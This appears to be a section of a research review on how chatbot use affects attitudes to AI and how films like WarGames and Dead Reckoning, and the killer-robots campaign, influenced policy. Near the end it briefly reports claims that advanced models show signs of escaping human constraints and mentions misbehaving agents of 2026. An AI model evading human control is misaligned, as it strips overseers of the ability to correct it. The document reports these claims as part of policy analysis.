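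Brief exposure to an assistant may be enough to change people's impressions of it. Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone in which reading as few as three of ChatGPT's answers led people to attribute greater mental capacities to it. In Colombatto and colleagues' own study, half the participants did the quiz with ChatGPT's supposed advice before rating its consciousness, and half did it afterwards. Those who did the quiz first gave ratings about 5 points higher (24 against 19), but a Bayesian analysis found no real evidence of a difference.

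Longer trials have mostly studied attachment and well-being. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 Americans either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They asked about attitudes to AI in all four surveys. They used the answers from the first survey to predict how human-like Replika would seem to participants, but didn't compare how attitudes changed in the two groups.

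People who liked AI at the start, or already believed that it could plan and act, later saw Replika as more human-like. So did people who wanted company on the first day, although loneliness itself made no difference. A survey could therefore find a link between use and belief that use had not caused. The analysis tested 29 characteristics on only 78 chatbot users, so the specific findings may not be reliable, but the general warning still applies. Some participants even attributed mental states to the word games, which is another reason to give little weight to a rating slightly above the minimum.

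*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra et al., 2025) compared 89 people, who were told to chat with an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot about personal matters every day, with 60 who carried on as normal. Over five weeks, attachment to AI rose 33 percentage points more in the first group, and perceived empathy in AI rose 26 points more. Using an assistant only for tasks such as drafting emails might not have had these effects.

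The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the largest, and it varied the chatbot as well as the amount of use. The researchers adjusted an open model's internal calculations to make it seek a relationship with the user to varying degrees. At one extreme it joked, claimed feelings and talked about itself, and at the other it was cold and formal. A group of 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

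On scales from 0 to 100, people who used the warmer versions of the AI felt about 10 points better understood than people who used the colder ones, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also saw the AI relatively more as a friend than as a tool, but did not find it any more helpful. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, because too much warmth put people off.

Frequent use can apparently make an assistant harder to give up without making it seem more like a person. Over the month, people in all conditions grew sadder about ending their conversations, but they also felt less understood and less connected. Similarly, in an older trial that Guingrich and Graziano describe, people liked a chatbot called Mitsuku less after seven short chats than at the start, and did not regard it as a friend.

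It is less clear whether using assistants makes AI seem more conscious. Kirk and colleagues report in their summary that beliefs about AI consciousness in general shifted after four weeks, but the summary doesn't give the direction. Their results on friendship suggest that an assistant's design matters at least as much as the time people spend with it. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was somewhat warmer than the unadjusted version in the experiment.

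*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The trial varied the topic of conversation and whether people typed or spoke. Participants who trusted the chatbot more, or saw it as a friend, ended up more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers offer these links only as hypotheses, because the trial did not assign people to trust the chatbot or see it as a friend, and it had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

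This evidence doesn't show how using an assistant affects people's fear of AI or the rules they want for it. Finding out would require a trial designed around those questions, which is getting harder to run because fewer people each year have never used a chatbot. Researchers could instead pay regular users to stop for a month, as economists have done with Facebook. The trial would also have to include agents that shop and send email, because an error such as buying the wrong item may teach users something about AI risk that four weeks of pleasant conversation would not.

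## Cases in which fiction entered politics

Experiments measure the average effect of a message on hundreds of people, but its effect on one president can matter more. Journalists and political scientists have described several cases in which a film apparently influenced a decision about computers or AI. These cases can show steps in that influence that surveys miss, such as what an official asked after watching. Judging a film's influence also requires knowing what the government was already doing.

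### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager unwittingly breaks into a military computer by telephone and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer, Joshua, doesn't distinguish the game from a real nuclear war and nearly launches America's missiles.

The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) describes President Ronald Reagan's response to the film *WarGames* in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*. Reagan watched the film at Camp David, the presidential retreat, the day after it opened in June 1983. The next Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, he recounted the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after asking the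 question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of telecommunications and computers.

Kaplan concludes that the film directly influenced policy. His best evidence is that Donald Latham, the Pentagon official to whom Vessey gave Reagan's question, became the main author of the directive NSDD-145.

The government's experts knew about the danger before the film. Latham knew that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he reasoned that other countries could do the same to the United States. According to *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA* (2016), specialists were already working on computer security in the 1960s. One of them, the engineer Willis Ware, warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a network and look through its files.

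Ware also advised the film's screenwriters. They asked him whether an outsider could reach a closed military computer by telephone, and he told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. As a government adviser, Ware had been warning of this risk for sixteen years before Reagan learned of it from the film.

Declassified papers suggest that some directive would have been issued even without *WarGames*. In August 1983 a National Security Council staff member convened a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. According to a CIA note attached to the group's draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), the NSA prepared the first version. The note also mentions another recent directive on telecommunications, so the rewrite may have been part of a wider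 overhaul unrelated to the film.

The film could more easily explain why the new draft covered computers. The CIA note describes this as a significant change of scope, and it came within three months of Reagan's question. But real hackers were also in the news that summer. Teenagers in Milwaukee broke into dozens of high-profile computers, and one of them, aged 17, testified before Congress (Associated Press, 2015). House members introduced six bills on computer crime during that session (*Attacks on computers*). Congress had already taken up the subject more than eight months before *WarGames* opened, in a House Judiciary Committee hearing (*Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981*, 1982).

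Agencies then fought over the draft for months. According to internal CIA papers (1983), which continue into February 1984, the agency's deputy director had computers removed from the draft, but the NSA then wrote a new version containing "all the things we were against". The NSA largely won. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), covers computers and puts the NSA's director in charge of protecting them. Reagan's interest may have helped the NSA, but the agency also had an ordinary reason to push for the policy, which increased its authority.

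The directive warns about break-ins, mainly by foreign governments, but does not address the danger of letting a machine control nuclear weapons, which almost destroys the world in *WarGames*. Officials acted on the part of the film's plot that matched a problem their own experts had already identified.

Congress later overrode the directive because Representative Jack Brooks and others did not want a spy agency overseeing civilian computers. *WarGames* probably brought the issue to the president's attention sooner, and it may have helped get computers included in the directive. It had much less influence on the policy's details or on which parts of it survived.

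### Biden and *Dead Reckoning*

The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) is the Entity, a sentient AI that has escaped human control and sinks a submarine. President Joe Biden watched the film at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, before signing an executive order on AI in October 2023. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, quotes Reed as saying that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

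Reed's remark implies that Biden was worried before he saw the film, and the rest of the report explains why. Biden's cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Labour and civil rights groups were also pressing the White House to deal with harms that AI was already causing. Biden met campaigners in San Francisco in June, before the film reached American cinemas in July, and told them to take as long as they needed.

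The reporters Boak and O'Brien describe a long meeting at which Biden and his aides finalised the order, but they mention no change that he made because of the film. The guidance on labelling AI-generated content is the rule closest to the plot, in which the Entity deceives people with false digital information. Boak and O'Brien trace this priority to the fake images and voices that Biden had encountered and to his concern that scammers would imitate older people's relatives on the phone. The order also required leading developers to share safety test results, which would be useful against a rogue AI, but this requirement built on commitments that companies had already made.

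Other outlets gave the film a larger role as they repeated the story. Two days after the Associated Press report, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, placed the start of his concern after the film, which is nearly the opposite of what Reed said. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

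### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Critics accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of using fiction on purpose. Surveys suggest that its name did little to frighten the public, but they can't show what the campaigners intended. To study their intentions, Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners and observed key events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*.

Carpenter's *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014) describes science fiction as mostly a burden to people campaigning to regulate killer robots, though they found a way to use it. Journalists were comparing military robots to the Terminator by 2007, years before the campaign began. When a network of concerned scientists and philosophers asked disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused, fearing that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction, and they launched the campaign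 only in April 2013. On this account, films about killer robots delayed an effort to regulate real ones, although the organisations may have had other reasons to wait, such as a lack of money or staff.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots chose its name partly because its members expected comparisons with science fiction whatever they called themselves. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament campaigns, explained the tactic by citing a *Game of Thrones* character's advice to wear an insult as armour. The campaigners used "killer robots" in press releases but "fully autonomous weapons" with governments and military lawyers. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and their coordinator, Mary Wareham, repeatedly told reporters that they were not talking about the Terminator.

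Delegates from 87 countries spoke at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014. According to Good Authority, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* on the floor. Only defenders of the weapons brought up science fiction, to portray their opponents' arguments as hype. Newspapers also drew on science fiction. *The Wall Street Journal*, for example, used the phrase "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" and printed a still from *RoboCop*.

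Campaigners had an interest in telling Carpenter that they avoided scare stories, but what they said at a public meeting is harder to dispute. Some opponents of the weapons later used fiction. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, worked with Stuart Russell on *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones kill students and politicians. Campaigners showed it during the Geneva talks. The drones have no feelings or wishes, and unknown people choose the victims, so the film illustrated the campaign's argument much better than *The Terminator* does.

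The treaty talks in Geneva have moved slowly mainly because they work by consensus, so one military power can block an agreement that most countries want. In 2023 governments gave a group of experts until 2026 to draw up the elements of a possible agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the same year as the target for a binding treaty, but governments had not agreed on one by the start of 2026.

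### *Her* and the voice of ChatGPT

In the dispute between OpenAI and Scarlett Johansson, fiction influenced how a company presented its product. In September 2023, Sam Altman publicly called the film *Her* prophetic about how people would use AI. That same month, according to Johansson's later statement, he asked her to voice ChatGPT and told her that people would find her voice comforting. In May 2024, he posted the film's title. He apparently wanted people to associate the film's warmth with an assistant that many of them found unfamiliar.

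It is less clear that *Her* determined the voice people heard. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the auditions and recordings took place before Altman approached Johansson, and records that *The Washington Post* examined supported this timing. Companies had also been selling assistants with pleasant female voices for years, so OpenAI might have chosen a similar voice even without the film.

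The film had a clearer effect on how people received the product. Altman's post invited comparisons between the new voice and Johansson's, and she cited it as a sign that the resemblance was intentional. Altman probably meant the reference to make the assistant attractive, but it helped her argue that OpenAI had imitated her without permission.

Johansson also called for legislation to protect people's rights over their own voices and likenesses. American senators had published a draft of such a bill, the NO FAKES Act, in October 2023, during a Hollywood strike in which actors sought protection against AI copies of themselves. The dispute therefore gave an existing proposal a famous example. The proposal concerned consent and ownership, so the conscious machine in *Her* had no bearing on it.

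### The debate of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the American government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development.

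In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His plan included outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

*Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, also published a warning. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) argued that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, 2026) reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such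 an authoritative Chinese outlet.

These warnings concern how quickly AI could improve, whether people could control it and who should check it. They resemble film plots, but their reasoning doesn't depend on films or on machines having feelings. People who worried about control could also point to the misbehaving agents of 2026 as real examples, which opponents of killer robots had largely lacked in 2013.

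Journalists did compare AI news with films. In a discussion on the American public radio network NPR, *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) looked back at the history of killer AI in cinema. According to NPR's summary, these stories now "feel more real than ever". Here, news about AI had made old film plots seem more believable. Some of the Budapest students had a similar reaction after using ChatGPT. One radio discussion can't show how common such comparisons were that autumn, and finding out would take a content analysis of the coverage.

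Critics can also dismiss a warning without calling it science fiction. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain. That objection questions the motives of the people giving the warning, so a campaigner can't answer it by avoiding references to the Terminator.

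Meanwhile, many Americans voted on AI's physical infrastructure over local concerns. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. They sided against data centres in nearly every case, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

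People might raise the same objections to a large factory, whatever it made. Ballots don't record voters' reasons, and some voters may also have wanted to slow AI down or simply have disliked technology companies. Still, the campaigns against data centres found arguments that worked without presenting AI as a conscious machine or a helpful assistant. Someone who likes ChatGPT and has never worried about Skynet can still vote against a data centre that might raise their electricity bill.

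### The films that changed nothing

Cases such as Reagan's are a poor guide to how often films influence policy, because people remember them for being good stories. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls *WarGames* one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* also credits the film with influencing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which it says grew out of NSDD-145.

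The link with the 1986 law has some basis, since Hackcurio's *Hacker Depictions* reports that legislators screened the film while developing the law. But the House was already considering a computer crime bill before the film came out. Short accounts tend to include the president asking a general about the film but omit the subcommittee hearing and the working group that revised a 1977 directive, because the president's question is more memorable.

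Coincidences are also likely when a president watches many films. Reagan saw several hundred in office. Suppose he saw 350, and one in 50 happened to be about a subject on which his government would have issued a policy within 15 months anyway. That would give:

350 / 50 = 7 coincidences

The fact that a policy followed a film proves little by itself. In the calculation, a historian who looked only for films followed by policies would find seven apparent cases of influence, none of them real. The evidence for *WarGames* is better because Reagan asked a question and officials answered it.

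*The Terminator* opened less than six weeks after Reagan signed NSDD-145. It became the film that people mention most often when they talk about dangerous AI, yet the Pentagon did not issue its first directive on autonomous weapons until 2012. Hardly anyone writes about the lack of an earlier directive, and aides don't usually tell reporters about films on rogue computers that a president enjoyed but never mentioned again.

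Fiction can also influence politics without producing an anecdote. An official who saw *The Terminator* at fourteen might argue for limits on autonomous weapons thirty years later without realizing that the film had shaped that view.
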